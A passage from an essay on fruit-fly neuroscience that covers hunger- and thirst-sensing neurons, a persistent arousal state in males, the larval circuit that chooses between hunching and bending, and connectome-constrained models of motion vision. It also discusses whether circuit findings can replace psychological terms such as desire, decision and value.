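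ISN activity looks more like a preference between eating and drinking than a desire for either. Low osmolality usually means that the fly has enough water, but starvation lowers it too, by about 30 milliosmoles per kilogram after a day without food. High ISN activity can therefore result from a lack of food, plenty of water, or both. If a fly is both starved and parched, its ISNs receive opposing signals and might be no more active than those of a fly that needs nothing. But a strong desire for food should be compatible with a strong desire for water.

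Such a preference would help keep the blood at the right concentration, because sugar raises osmolality and water lowers it. But the difference between a fly that is both hungry and thirsty and one that is neither must lie partly elsewhere. Jourjine and colleagues note that other neurons process sugar and water rewards separately, and *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* (2021) describes thirst as a state that drives flies to seek water as well as drink it.

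### Following the signal through the map

González Segarra, Pontes and colleagues (2023), in *Hunger- and thirst-sensing neurons modulate a neuroendocrine network*, used the FlyWire map to find out where the ISNs send their signal, but first they needed to know what the ISNs release. Of the common transmitters and neuropeptides they suppressed, only dILP3, an insulin-like peptide, affected how much thirsty flies drank. Without dILP3 in the ISNs, flies took less sugar and more water, as they do when the ISNs are silent. FlyWire's transmitter predictions don't cover dILP3, so nobody could have learned from the map that the ISNs use it.

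The map did help researchers choose which neurons to study next. The ISNs make five or more synapses with each of 104 cells. Of these, 64 send fibres to a region of the upper brain that controls hormone release, and eight are descending neurons, through which hunger might affect walking or digestion. Nobody had previously studied the cell that receives the most input from the ISNs. González Segarra and colleagues named it BiT and found that stimulating the ISNs inhibits it. Although BiT receives only 7.4 per cent of the ISNs' output synapses, activating it alone was enough to make flies take less sugar and more water, and reducing its output had the opposite effect.

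The pattern is less clear downstream of BiT. BiT has many synapses onto four neurons that probably respond to an appetite peptide from the gut and brain, and these four affect water intake but not sugar intake. Another group, the CCAP neurons, shifts sugar and water intake in opposite directions, as the ISNs do, although the map shows only weak and indirect links between the CCAP neurons and the ISNs. BiT also inhibits the cells that produce most of the brain's insulin-like peptides. Activating those cells increased sugar intake in these experiments, but several earlier studies had found that it limits feeding. González Segarra and colleagues suspect that the results conflict partly because the flies were deprived to different degrees. If so, activating the same cells can increase or reduce feeding depending on how deprived the fly is, which the wiring diagram does not show.

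### Hunger at the sugar-sensing neurons

The ISNs are only one route by which hunger affects feeding. In *Visualizing Neuromodulation In Vivo*, Inagaki, Ben-Tabou de-Leon and colleagues (2012) argued that nobody can predict behaviour from a connectome alone, because the brain has a chemical map as well as a synaptic one. To chart part of the chemical map, they engineered a dopamine receptor that leaves a lasting, visible trace. When dopamine binds to the receptor, an enzyme cuts off an attached protein, which moves into the cell's nucleus and switches on a marker gene. With this method and genetic tests, they found that hungry flies release dopamine onto their sugar-sensing neurons, the first cells in the pathway. More calcium then enters these neurons when the fly tastes sugar, so the same drop produces a stronger signal.

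This dopamine probably comes from a single neuron, according to the review *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* (2019). The neuron becomes more active the longer a fly starves. Silencing it makes starved flies less likely to extend the proboscis to sugar, and making it more excitable makes even fed flies more likely to do so. To see where else hunger enters the circuit, *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022) compared fed and hungry flies while activating neurons at successive points along it. Hunger made a difference when the activated neurons were sensory neurons or either of two types one step further in, but not when they were closer to the muscles. A modeller could therefore give the simulated fly a crude form of hunger by increasing the response of a few cells near the start of the pathway.

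Very hungry flies also put up with bitter food. Inagaki found that mild starvation raises sensitivity to sugar through neuropeptide F and dopamine, while severe starvation lowers sensitivity to bitterness through AKH and a different peptide, short neuropeptide F. He found no interaction between the two pathways. The fly therefore seems to make the two changes separately, although one strong desire for food would have explained both.

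Hunger also adjusts the sense of smell. *Starvation promotes concerted modulation of appetitive olfactory behavior via parallel neuromodulatory circuits* (2015) reports that disabling two peptide signals in the smell neurons of starved flies made their response to food odour indistinguishable from that of fed flies.

Recent work has found more influences on the same taste neurons. *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor* (2026) identifies brain neurons that sense glucose and regulate sensitivity to sweetness. *Sexual failure decreases sweet taste perception in male Drosophila via dopaminergic signaling* (2025) reports that males' sweet-sensing neurons respond less to sugar after the males fail to mate. Because failing to mate can also weaken the response to sugar, a weak response is not a reliable sign that the fly has had enough to eat.

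### A male that stays aroused

Hunger and thirst last about as long as the body's need does, but some other states persist without any continuing need or stimulus. Male flies have a group of neurons called P1, which respond to the scent of females. When an experimenter activates P1 with light in a solitary male, the fly extends a wing and sings his courtship song, continuing for minutes after the light goes off. Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015), in *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, found that activating eight to ten P1 neurons also makes males fight, and that the fighting continues for minutes after the activation ends.

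P1 activity fades within tens of seconds, so something else must sustain the male's behavior. Jung, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons that Function within an Integrator to Promote a Persistent Behavioral State*, looked for cells that stay active longer. They stimulated P1 with light while recording from about 190 other neurons per fly and found a small cluster, called pCd, whose response faded with a time constant of about 83 seconds, compared with about 15 for P1. Silencing pCd greatly reduced singing and fighting after the light went off but did not change the wing movements while it was on.

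Activating pCd in a male on his own had no visible effect. With a dead female present, it greatly increased his courtship, and the increase continued for several minutes after the light went off. It also made pairs of males more aggressive, but only with a dead female nearby. So pCd activity strengthens and prolongs courtship and aggression that other cues have started, but does not start either behaviour itself.

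Jung and colleagues described this with a leaky integrator, which works like a tank that fills and drains at once. The simplest equation of this kind is

d*A*/d*t* = *R* − *TA*

where *A* is the level of arousal, *R* is the rate at which cues from other flies add to it, and *T* sets how quickly it leaks away. The level settles at *R*/*T*, where filling and leaking balance. Males courting a dead female start near that level and keep up a steady rate of wing extensions for 15 minutes. Males fighting each other start far below it, so their aggression climbs. With pCd silenced, courtship faded over the 15 minutes and aggression failed to climb. These look like different defects, but a larger *T* accounts for both, and Jung and colleagues could fit the data by letting only *T* differ between normal and silenced flies.

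A good fit does not show that neurons implement the tank, so the researchers also interfered with the neural activity. They stimulated P1, waited 25 seconds, and then inhibited pCd for about 10 seconds. The activity of pCd dropped by about 68 per cent and did not recover. The same treatment of a neighbouring cluster, which P1 also activates for a long time, caused only a temporary dip. When the researchers stimulated pCd directly, its activity faded quickly, with a time constant of about 13 seconds. pCd is therefore necessary for holding the state but can't hold it alone.

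A more natural version of the experiment used five minutes with a live female instead of light. After she was gone, the males lunged at other males more than usual. Briefly silencing pCd during the fight removed this effect, but briefly silencing P1 did not.

This state is better called arousal than desire, because it has no evident goal of its own. It strengthens courtship or aggression, depending on the cues the male meets. A desire to mate would explain his singing, and perhaps his fighting if a female were there to compete for, but it explains less well why he attacks a rival after she has gone. The state also differs from hunger, since a hungry fly with nothing to eat goes looking for food, while a lone male with active pCd neurons does nothing that an observer can see.

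Researchers have not settled how the network keeps itself active. The review *Cholecystokinin/sulfakinin peptide signaling* (2022) describes a loop of pCd neurons and neurons that release neuropeptide F, in which activity can feed back on itself and sustain courtship. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) notes that slow chemical changes inside cells or lingering hormones could also keep an animal aggressive, and that researchers can now test whether looped wiring does so. A connectome can reveal such a loop, but not whether activity was circulating in it when the fly died.

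### Usnea and the rest of what the map omits

Usnea, one of the cell types that the feeding simulation gets wrong, seems to work through a neuropeptide. Activating it makes real flies extend the proboscis, and silencing it makes them less likely to extend it to sugar. The simulation showed neither effect, although it included all of Usnea's mapped connections. To test whether a neuropeptide was involved, Shiu and colleagues suppressed *amontillado*, a gene whose enzyme helps cut finished peptides out of longer precursor molecules, in Usnea alone. This had the same effect as silencing the whole neuron.

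Shiu and colleagues conclude only that Usnea's activity may require peptide processing. Their experiment doesn't identify the peptide or the cells that receive it. González Segarra and colleagues, who had identified a peptide in the ISNs, suppressed the same gene there and also reproduced the effect of silencing the neurons. Usnea synapses directly onto the sugar and water taste neurons, where hunger also acts, so it may adjust their sensitivity.

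Neuropeptides are difficult to add to a wiring diagram because they can spread beyond the wired connections. *A connectome is not enough* (Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, 2021) gives the example of SIFamide, a peptide involved in sleep and sexual behaviour. Only four neurons are thought to release it, but receptors for it occur throughout the brain. Dopamine acts over a shorter range, within about two thousandths of a millimetre of its release in the fly's learning centre. There are hundreds of known or suspected neuromodulators, and therefore tens of thousands of possible pairs, and the effect of two together may not be the sum of their separate effects.

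Other omissions concern the connections themselves:

- **Electrical synapses.** At these junctions, current passes directly from one cell to the next. The electron microscope images used for connectomes show them poorly. Researchers could narrow down their locations by finding out which cells make the necessary proteins and which of those cells touch.
- **Receptors.** The effect of a transmitter depends on the receptor it meets, and one transmitter can have many kinds. Without them the sign, strength and speed of a connection remain uncertain even when the transmitter is known.
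- **Learning.** In the fly's learning centre, experience appears to change the strength of existing synapses without adding or removing any, so a trained fly and an untrained one could have the same map.
- **Ongoing activity.** A map does not record how active each neuron normally is. The simulation's assumption that all of them start silent probably explains its failure with the Phantom neurons.

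Together such omissions can matter a great deal. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades, but when Randi and colleagues (2023) used calcium imaging to measure how activity spreads from neuron to neuron in the worm, they found that anatomy alone predicted this spread poorly. Shiu and colleagues cite this work as a sign of how much signalling takes place outside synapses, and they expect their own model to do badly wherever such signalling is extensive.

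Researchers could add most of these missing facts to a better map, including which cells release dILP3, which carry its receptor, and how dILP3 affects those cells. But no such map could include how hungry the fly is, because that changes from hour to hour. A full mechanistic explanation of why a fly drank at noon needs both the extended map and the fly's state at noon.

### One desire or many adjustments

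Someone who believes that flies have desires will say that this changing state is what "desire" means. Findings on the hormone AKH support this view. *Endocrine cybernetics* (2022) reports that AKH makes hungry flies walk more, which suggests a search for food. AKH also raises their sugar intake through the ISNs and makes them less choosy by quieting bitter-sensing neurons. These effects involve different neurons and movements, but all help a hungry fly get fed. Anyone who supposes that the fly wants food would also expect starvation to strengthen food-getting behaviours that nobody has yet traced to a circuit. A list of known pathways gives no reason to expect this.

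The opposing view is that the missing factor is only more mechanism. A hormone in the blood reaches many cells at once and changes each in its own way, which is enough to explain why the changes coincide. In a drought, a hormone similarly closes the pores of a plant's leaves and slows its growth, yet few people conclude that the plant wants water. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen write that engineers understand a system when they can predict what will happen if some part is disabled or activated. A neuroscientist with the extended map and the fly's hormone levels might meet that standard without using the word "want".

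But if a desire can itself be a neural state, as Kim proposes, the disagreement must be about what kind of mechanism the fly has. The fly might have a central state that represents getting food, drives whatever behaviour would achieve it, and combines with what the fly has learned about where food is. It would be reasonable to call that state a desire. Or the fly might have a dozen separate adjustments to taste, smell and movement that share a few chemical triggers. "Hunger" would then name a condition of the body and its scattered effects, and "the fly wants food" would be a convenient summary of them.

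The present evidence leans towards scattered adjustments. Sugar sensitivity and bitter tolerance have separate pathways, experimenters can remove hunger's effect on smell by treating the smell neurons alone, and some cells downstream of the ISNs affect only water. The ISNs are the best candidate for something more central, because activating these four cells shifts two behaviours as a real need would. But the two ISN studies measured eating, drinking and proboscis extension, all responses to something already touching the fly. Neither study tested whether a fed fly with active ISNs would set out to find food.

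The first experiment should test whether activating the ISNs in a fed fly also makes it search, follow food odours and accept bitter food. If it does, the ISNs would be acting as a common source of hungry behaviour, and silencing them in a starved fly should weaken all these behaviours together. If only intake changes, the ISNs would be making one of many separate adjustments. Experimenters could also look for a common source without manipulating neurons, by starving many flies for the same time and comparing individuals. If a central state varies in strength from fly to fly, the flies most sensitive to sugar should also be the most tolerant of bitterness and the most persistent searchers. If the pathways are independent, these traits should be less closely related, although differences in AKH level could produce some correlation by themselves.

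Neither result would rule out the plant's kind of coordination, in which one signal sets off a fixed list of responses. Ruling it out requires evidence that the state works together with something the fly has learned. Inagaki notes that food deprivation affects whether flies act on memories of food, so hunger has some influence beyond the senses. Suppose an experimenter taught flies that one odour goes with sugar and another with water, and then activated the ISNs in flies that needed neither. If the flies approached the sugar odour and ignored the water odour, the state would be guiding them by what they had learned, which no innate response to sugar could do. A devaluation test, which spoils the food after the flies have learned, would be stricter. If active ISNs merely made flies respond more strongly to sugar on the proboscis, a neuroscientist could describe the neurons' whole effect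 as a change in sensitivity, and "desire" would add nothing.

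## A larva's choice of response and whether circuit terms can replace psychological ones

A fly larva struck by a puff of air can respond in several ways, but only one at a time. It may hunch, pulling its head back into its body, or bend its head to the side. Neuroscientists call this a choice or a decision, and they have traced many of the neurons that determine it. Philosophers disagree about whether a science will stop using psychological terms once researchers have found the circuits. The papers on the larva show what happened to these terms in one small case.

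### How the circuit settles on a hunch or a bend

Masson, Laurent and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying neural substrates of competitive interactions and sequence transitions during mechanosensory responses*, filmed 13,831 control larvae and used software to sort their movements into hunching, bending, stopping, backing up and crawling. In the three seconds after the puff began, crawling led to a hunch 31.5 per cent of the time and to a bend 21.5 per cent. Half of all hunches led to a bend, and the reverse was less common. The same larva could also respond differently when the same puff was repeated, so a rule that pairs the puff with a single movement doesn't describe the behaviour.

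In *Competitive Disinhibition Mediates Behavioral Choice and Sequences in Drosophila* (2016), Jovanic, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues reconstructed the circuit. The puff excites chordotonal neurons, which sense stretch and vibration in the body wall. The chordotonal neurons excite two types of neuron in the nerve cord, Basin-1 and Basin-2. If only Basin-1 is active, the larva hunches, and if both are active, it bends. Basin-1 responded every time in their recordings and Basin-2 only sometimes, so whether the larva hunches or bends depends on Basin-2.

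The chordotonal neurons also excite two groups of inhibitory neurons, LNa and LNb. These groups inhibit each other, so a small difference in their activity tends to grow. LNa also inhibits Basin-2. When LNa is more active, Basin-2 stays quiet and the larva hunches. When LNb is more active, it suppresses LNa, which leaves Basin-2 free to respond. Removing inhibition from a cell in this way is called disinhibition.

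Disinhibition also stabilises the bend. Basin-2 excites an inhibitory neuron called Handle-b, which inhibits LNa, so Basin-2 can keep firing. Jovanic and colleagues proposed that a bend often follows a hunch because activity in the hunching pathway weakens the inhibition on Basin-2. Once Basin-2 is active, it suppresses hunching, so the sequence usually runs in one direction.

de Tredern, Manceau and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions*, updated a computer model of this circuit. Each group of neurons has a single firing rate, and synapse counts set the strength of the links between groups. A share *w* of the chordotonal input goes to LNa and the rest, 1 − *w*, goes to LNb. At low *w* both Basins become active, which corresponds to a bend. Above a threshold only Basin-1 stays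 strongly active, which corresponds to a hunch. Lowering the maximum rate of LNa from 20 to 18 arbitrary units, to represent a larva fed only sugar, raises the threshold, so a wider range of inputs leads to a bend.

The model explains how a slight imbalance produces an all-or-nothing result, but not why *w* should differ between two identical puffs, because the modellers set *w* by hand. So it doesn't explain why this larva hunched this time, and calling the outcome a decision doesn't explain it either.

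### Switching the neurons on and off

De Tredern and colleagues checked several of these links in living larvae. When they silenced Handle-b, an LNa neuron called Griddle-2 responded more strongly to vibration. When they silenced Griddle-2 in normally fed larvae, Handle-b responded more strongly. The two neurons therefore inhibit each other, as the wiring suggests. Silencing Handle-b also almost abolished Basin-2's response in normally fed larvae, and activating Handle-b increased it. In larvae fed only sugar, silencing Griddle-2 made Basin-2 respond less, even though Griddle-2 belongs to the group that suppresses it. The researchers suggest that other inhibitory pathways may take over.

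*Neural circuits underlying context-dependent competition between defensive actions in Drosophila larvae* (Lehman, Barré and colleagues, 2025) traces the circuit beyond the Basins. Basin-1 contacts the cells A08m and A08x, while Basin-2 and a related type, Basin-4, contact A19c. The genetic line used to target A19c also labels a second cell, the thoracic descending neuron (TDN), which the chordotonal neurons contact directly. In the table, a head cast is a bend in which the larva swings its head from side to side. A roll is a sideways escape from something harmful, and larvae rarely roll in response to air.

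| Neurons | Manipulation | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Basin-2 | silenced during a puff | fewer head casts, more hunches |
| Basin-2 alone, or all Basins | activated during a puff | fewer hunches, with the larger drop for all Basins |
| A08m, A08x and three related cells | silenced during a puff | fewer hunches |
| A19c and TDN | silenced during a puff | more hunches |
| A19c and TDN | activated three seconds before a puff | no hunches |
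| A19c and TDN | activated without a puff | 67% of larvae curl into a C, and 70% of curls lead to a roll |
| A19c and TDN | activated during a puff | 45% of larvae curl into a C, and 30% of curls lead to a roll |

To separate A19c from TDN, Lehman and colleagues used a genetic method that makes a random subset of the labelled cells sensitive to light. The light-sensitive cells included several A19c cells and no TDNs in the four larvae that rolled, and at least one pair of TDNs and few or no A19c cells in the five that hunched. The sample is small, but it suggests that one genetic line contains neurons with opposite effects. This probably explains why activating the line makes larvae roll, yet silencing it when all the Basins are active makes them roll *more*. Silencing presumably removes TDN's normal restraint on rolling.

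A19c also shows why it is risky to infer a neuron's function from its wiring. It receives input from Basin-2, which responds to vibration, but A19c did not respond to vibration. When the researchers activated A19c with light, vibration reduced its activity. Vibration apparently also excites some neuron that inhibits A19c strongly enough to cancel the input from Basin-2.

### The circuit's place in the larval brain

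The Basins and the inhibitory neurons around them lie in the nerve cord, so the competition between hunching and bending begins before the signal reaches the brain. But neurons descending from the brain and the suboesophageal zone provide 31 per cent of TDN's input, compared with 8 per cent of A19c's. The brain may therefore influence how readily the larva hunches.

Masson and colleagues also searched the whole nervous system for neurons involved in the choice. They silenced small groups of neurons in 567 genetic lines, and the whole study covered about 290,000 larvae. In 66 lines, the response to air changed in a way that merited following up the neurons. These neurons were spread across the nerve cord and the brain, which fits a decision distributed over many sites better than one made in a single centre.

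Winding and colleagues' analysis of the larval brain gives a similar impression. Their algorithm starts a signal in chosen neurons and passes it on with a probability that depends on the number of synapses. Every output neuron of the brain lies within three connections of an incoming neuron. Most also receive information from the same sense by longer routes of up to eight connections. On average, a neuron descending to the nerve cord receives signals from each sense by routes of three different lengths. Winding and colleagues compare this wiring to artificial neural networks in which some connections skip layers, so that later layers receive both raw and heavily processed information.

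Signals also travel backwards. Forty-one per cent of the brain's neurons are part of at least one loop, in which a neuron they influence sends a signal back to them within five connections. The loops are densest around the mushroom body, the brain's learning centre. Its Kenyon cells, which encode stimuli such as odours, have almost no loops. But an average dopamine neuron that drives learning receives signals back from 57 per cent of the neurons it influences, and an average output neuron of the learning centre does so from 45 per cent. All these dopamine neurons also receive feedback from descending neurons, which probably carry motor commands. The learning centre may therefore receive information about what the larva is doing as well as what it senses.

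The algorithm treats excitation and inhibition alike. It would find the air-puff circuit's route from the chordotonal neurons through LNa to Basin-2 without showing that this route inhibits Basin-2. The analysis shows where signals could go and return, but the choice between a hunch and a bend depends on which connections are inhibitory. Marta Zlatic, who led the mapping, told Dattaro in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* that the connectome "generates a lot of hypotheses".

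### Four predictions about psychological words

Biologists argued about the minds of simple animals long before anyone could trace such circuits. Around 1900 the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained many of their movements as tropisms, like a plant's turning towards light. On his account, light from one side makes an insect's muscles pull unequally until it faces the light, and we need not suppose that the insect likes light. The zoologist Herbert Jennings thought that simple animals' behaviour was too flexible for this explanation. He watched the single-celled *Stentor* respond to a stream of irritating particles by bending aside, then reversing the beat of its cilia, then contracting, and finally detaching itself and swimming away. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906) he remarked that people would attribute hunger and desire to amoebas if amoebas were large enough to meet every day.

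In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argued that belief and desire belong to a theory, folk psychology, and that this theory is radically false. He said it explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, has barely improved since ancient Greece, and connects poorly with the rest of science. He expected a mature neuroscience to displace it, as chemistry displaced phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release. On this view, called eliminativism, psychological words in a paper about larvae are stopgaps that researchers should drop as the circuits become known.

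John Bickle, a reductionist, makes a milder prediction. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003) he describes research in which experimenters intervene on cells or molecules and track the effects on behaviour. Once they have established the links, the cellular account explains the behaviour. Psychological terms can still help researchers decide what to study and describe what the animal did, but they no longer explain why it did it.

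Jerry Fodor (1974) expected psychological terms to remain useful in explanations. In *Special Sciences* he accepted that every psychological event is also a physical one, but denied that the categories of psychology match those of physics. His example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. Each payment is a physical event, but coins, banknotes and cheques share no physical property that would let a physicist state the law. Psychology is likewise autonomous if its generalisations group together states that differ physically. A word such as "decision" should then survive in research on the larva if it appears in a generalisation that also holds for animals with other circuits.

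In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that finding the neurons that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour doesn't amount to understanding it. They thought scientists must first analyse the behaviour carefully enough to know what task the animal performs and how it might perform it. In the same year, Jonas and Kording showed how such findings can mislead by disabling the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of three video games, such as *Donkey Kong*, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they were specialised for that game. On this view, circuit research on the larva should run into problems wherever it describes behaviour too crudely.

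### Which words explain and which only label

In many sentences about the larva, "response" could replace "decision" with no loss of information. "Decision" in these sentences means that one stimulus has several possible, mutually exclusive outcomes. Once the circuit was known, researchers could describe the same fact by reporting whether Basin-2 was active. *A disinhibitory mechanism biases Drosophila innate light preference* uses "choice behavior" in an equally minimal sense, to mean turning a sensory signal into a change of direction, so the term labels a motor outcome.

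"Competition" was a more useful term, at least for a while. Masson and colleagues reasoned that silencing a neuron needed for sensing air should weaken every response, whereas silencing one that takes part in a competition should make one action rarer and another more common. Twenty-five of their 66 lines fitted the second pattern. The criterion is imperfect because a larva that doesn't hunch has more time to bend, so the probabilities could shift in opposite directions even if the two pathways never interacted. The wiring and the recordings from Griddle-2 and Handle-b are better evidence of mutual inhibition. Researchers used a loosely psychological idea to decide where to look, then explained the choice in terms of neurons, much as Bickle would expect.

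*Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* describes action selection as the problem of selecting one behaviour, while remaining able to switch, when several drives require the same muscles at once. It therefore makes sense to look for both mutual inhibition and something that stabilises the selected behaviour. Winding and colleagues use the term more loosely, associating it with neurons that lie between the outputs of the learning centre and the neurons descending to the nerve cord. In their analysis, it mostly refers to a position in the wiring, with a guess about what happens there.

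"Value" is the psychological term most likely to explain anything here. Winding and colleagues describe an output neuron of the learning centre, MBON-m1, that compares signals for good and bad. Raising its activity promotes approach, and lowering it promotes avoidance. Its inputs combine what the larva has learned about a stimulus with an innate response to it. The term "value" covers both an odour the larva has learned to associate with sugar and an odour that is attractive from birth, although the two reach MBON-m1 by different routes. It also implies that a strong enough aversion should cancel either attraction. A list of the neurons involved would not make that generalisation obvious. Fodor's view fits "value" better than it fits "decision".

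But "value" can mean much less elsewhere. De Tredern and colleagues considered whether a change of diet alters the "perceived value" of an air puff. They tested this by measuring the responses of the chordotonal neurons, found no significant difference, and turned to inhibitory neurons downstream for an explanation. In that experiment, "perceived value" meant the sensitivity of a sense organ. The result doesn't rule out a change in value in the richer sense that applies to MBON-m1, since that could depend on neurons beyond the sense organ.

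The plainest terms, the names for the larva's actions, changed the most. In 2016 the circuit seemed to determine which of two competing actions, "hunch" or "bend", the larva performed. The two 2025 papers divide bending into the head cast, which is exploratory, and the static bend, a held curved posture that they treat as protective. Because the old category had combined these two actions, De Tredern and colleagues had to silence Basin-2 again, and they found that it promotes head casts and suppresses hunches. Lehman and colleagues also separated the C-shaped curl from the other bends, and the hunch from a contraction of both head and tail.

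This is good evidence for Krakauer and colleagues' view. The wiring could not have revealed that "bend" covered two kinds of action, and experiments that counted only bends would have concealed it. A19c's role also looked different once researchers studied more behaviours. In tests with air alone, it appeared to suppress hunching, and its part in rolling became clear only when Lehman and colleagues activated it and tested harmful stimuli. Behaviour had to be analysed well for the circuit results to make sense, but the analysis did not have to be finished first. Nobody had described the head-and-tail contraction as part of the escape sequence until researchers produced it by activating these neurons.

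The new categories are also partly conventional. De Tredern and colleagues separate static bends from head casts by a speed threshold, which they adjust for each genetic line. Because larvae rarely hunch twice, their software also counts a second hunch as a head cast, a rule they checked against the recordings. These choices are reasonable, but a change in the probability of a response depends partly on them. A reductionist who wants to explain the hunch in terms of neurons must still rely on someone's definition of a hunch.

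### A thinner vocabulary than belief and desire

The record so far gives eliminativists little support. Nine years after the first reconstruction, "decision" was still in the title of a paper that identifies the individual neurons responsible. But the word may survive only out of habit, just as astronomers still talk about sunrise. Nine years is also a short time, and Churchland's prediction was about a mature neuroscience. More importantly, his targets were belief and desire, and these papers hardly use either idea, so they can't show that eliminativism is wrong. The closest they come is "motivational drive", which de Tredern and colleagues use to explain why deprived larvae explore more.

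The term "value" supports Fodor's position better, but some of the most general terms in this research belong to neither psychology nor the biology of particular cells. De Tredern and colleagues note that mutual inhibition between inhibitory neurons appears to play a similar role in other species and brain areas, so "competitive disinhibition" can apply to circuits made of quite different neurons. The term is autonomous in something like Fodor's sense, because it doesn't depend on the details of Griddle-2. Yet it describes an organisation of excitation and inhibition, and would apply just as well to an electronic circuit with no goals.

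The larva's choice between a hunch and a bend can be described in circuit terms. The circuit turns a balance of inputs into one of a few movements. It doesn't seem to contain one state for the danger and another for a goal that could combine with other information. Saying that the larva hunches because it believes there is danger and wants to protect itself predicts nothing about its response to the air puff beyond what the circuit and its sensitivity to diet already predict.

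The learning centre is a more promising place to look for beliefs and desires, because the value it gives an odour depends on experience. But a need cannot select the right memory if the larva has learned only how good or bad an odour is. The larva must also have learned which food an odour signals.

Michael Schleyer and colleagues (2015) tested part of this in *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila*. They trained larvae to associate an odour with either sugar or an amino acid, then tested them in the presence of one of these rewards. Larvae tended to stop tracking the odour when the reward it signalled was already there, but a different reward did not have the same effect. Their memory therefore contained something about the kind of reward as well as its value, which resembles a belief about what the odour leads to. But the experiment varied the available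 food, not the larva's needs, so it doesn't show that a particular need selects the matching memory. Researchers could test this by depriving larvae of either sugar or protein and letting them choose between an odour associated with sugar and one associated with an amino acid.

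## Motion vision and the use of an assumed task to complete the wiring diagram

The feeding simulation needs only one free parameter because it uses the same threshold and time constant for every neuron and the same strength for every synapse. Real neurons and synapses vary in these properties, and a connectome doesn't record the differences.

A model of motion vision needs more precise timing than a model of feeding, because a circuit can detect which way something moved only by comparing the light at one place a moment ago with the light at a neighbouring place now. Researchers who modelled the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye, therefore had hundreds of unknown values to find. They assumed that the circuit's task is to detect motion and used a computer to search for values that let it do so. The resulting models predicted much of what real neurons do. An assumption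 about what the circuit is for had helped to show how it works, which seems to count against the view that talk of purposes will become redundant once the wiring is known.

### Two circuits with the same wiring

Suppose an eye has two light sensors, one on the left and one on the right. The left sensor excites a relay cell, A, and the right sensor excites another, B. Both relays excite a detector, D, through the same number of synapses. Each relay is leaky, so its voltage *V* obeys

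*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + input

where *τ* is its time constant. A brief flash makes the voltage jump, after which it decays in proportion to e^(−*t*/*τ*). Let each flash raise its relay to 1, and let D respond only if A and B together exceed 1.5. A moving spot takes 50 milliseconds to get from one sensor to the other.

| Network | Time constant of A | Time constant of B | Peak input to D, spot moving right | Peak input to D, spot moving left |
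|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 ms | 10 ms | 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, D responds | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, D stays silent |
| Second | 10 ms | 100 ms | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, D stays silent | 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, D responds |

In the first network, a spot moving right excites A first, and A decays slowly enough that its activity is still 0.61 when B reaches 1. A spot moving left excites B first, and B has almost completely decayed by the time A is excited. Swapping the time constants reverses D's preferred direction, although the connectome would be the same for both networks. D would respond to both directions if both relays were slow, and to neither if both were fast.

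Now suppose a researcher knows that each relay is either slow or fast and that D's task is to signal direction. These facts rule out equal time constants, but both networks in the table remain possible. The researcher could tell which is correct by recording how long A stays active after one flash, and could then predict D's preferred direction without recording from D. Recording from the light sensors would not help, because they behave identically in both networks.

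Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem in networks built from connectomes. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, summarises their result as showing that connectivity alone often leaves a network's activity underdetermined, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the ambiguity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work with a similar result.

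### Training an optic lobe to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, pieced together a map of 64 cell types from earlier partial reconstructions. They repeated it across 721 columns, each serving one facet of the eye, which gave them 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron follows a fuller version of the relay's equation:

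*τᵢ* d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + *Vᵢ*ʳᵉˢᵗ + Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* *f*(*Vⱼ*) + *eᵢ*

Here *V*ʳᵉˢᵗ is the resting voltage, and *e* is the light reaching the cell, which is zero except in photoreceptors. The function *f* passes on positive voltages and sets negative ones to zero, so a neuron below its threshold sends nothing. The weight *w* is the number of synapses, multiplied by a sign and by the strength of a single synapse. The synapse counts came from electron microscopy, and the signs came mostly from the genes each cell type expresses.

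The time constants, resting voltages and single-synapse strengths were unknown. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and that all connections from one given type to another share a single-synapse strength. This left 734 free parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths. (There are 65 rather than 64 because one cell type counts as two units.) A network of this size in which every neuron could connect to every other with any strength would have about 2.2 billion free parameters.

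To find the 734 values, the researchers trained the network on clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of apparent movement at each point of the image. A separate decoder turned the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only the activity at the current instant, so the fly network had to compare past and present. Training adjusted the decoder and the 734 values together to reduce the error, using no recordings from real neurons. The team trained 50 models because different values might do the task about equally well.

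They then compared the models' neurons with recordings from 26 published studies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and that the neurons feeding T4 are insensitive to direction. In the best-performing group of models, T4 receives fast excitation and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position, as recordings from real T4 neurons suggest. One of the models' mistakes was that the cell type Tm4 responded to a flash with a voltage change in the wrong direction.

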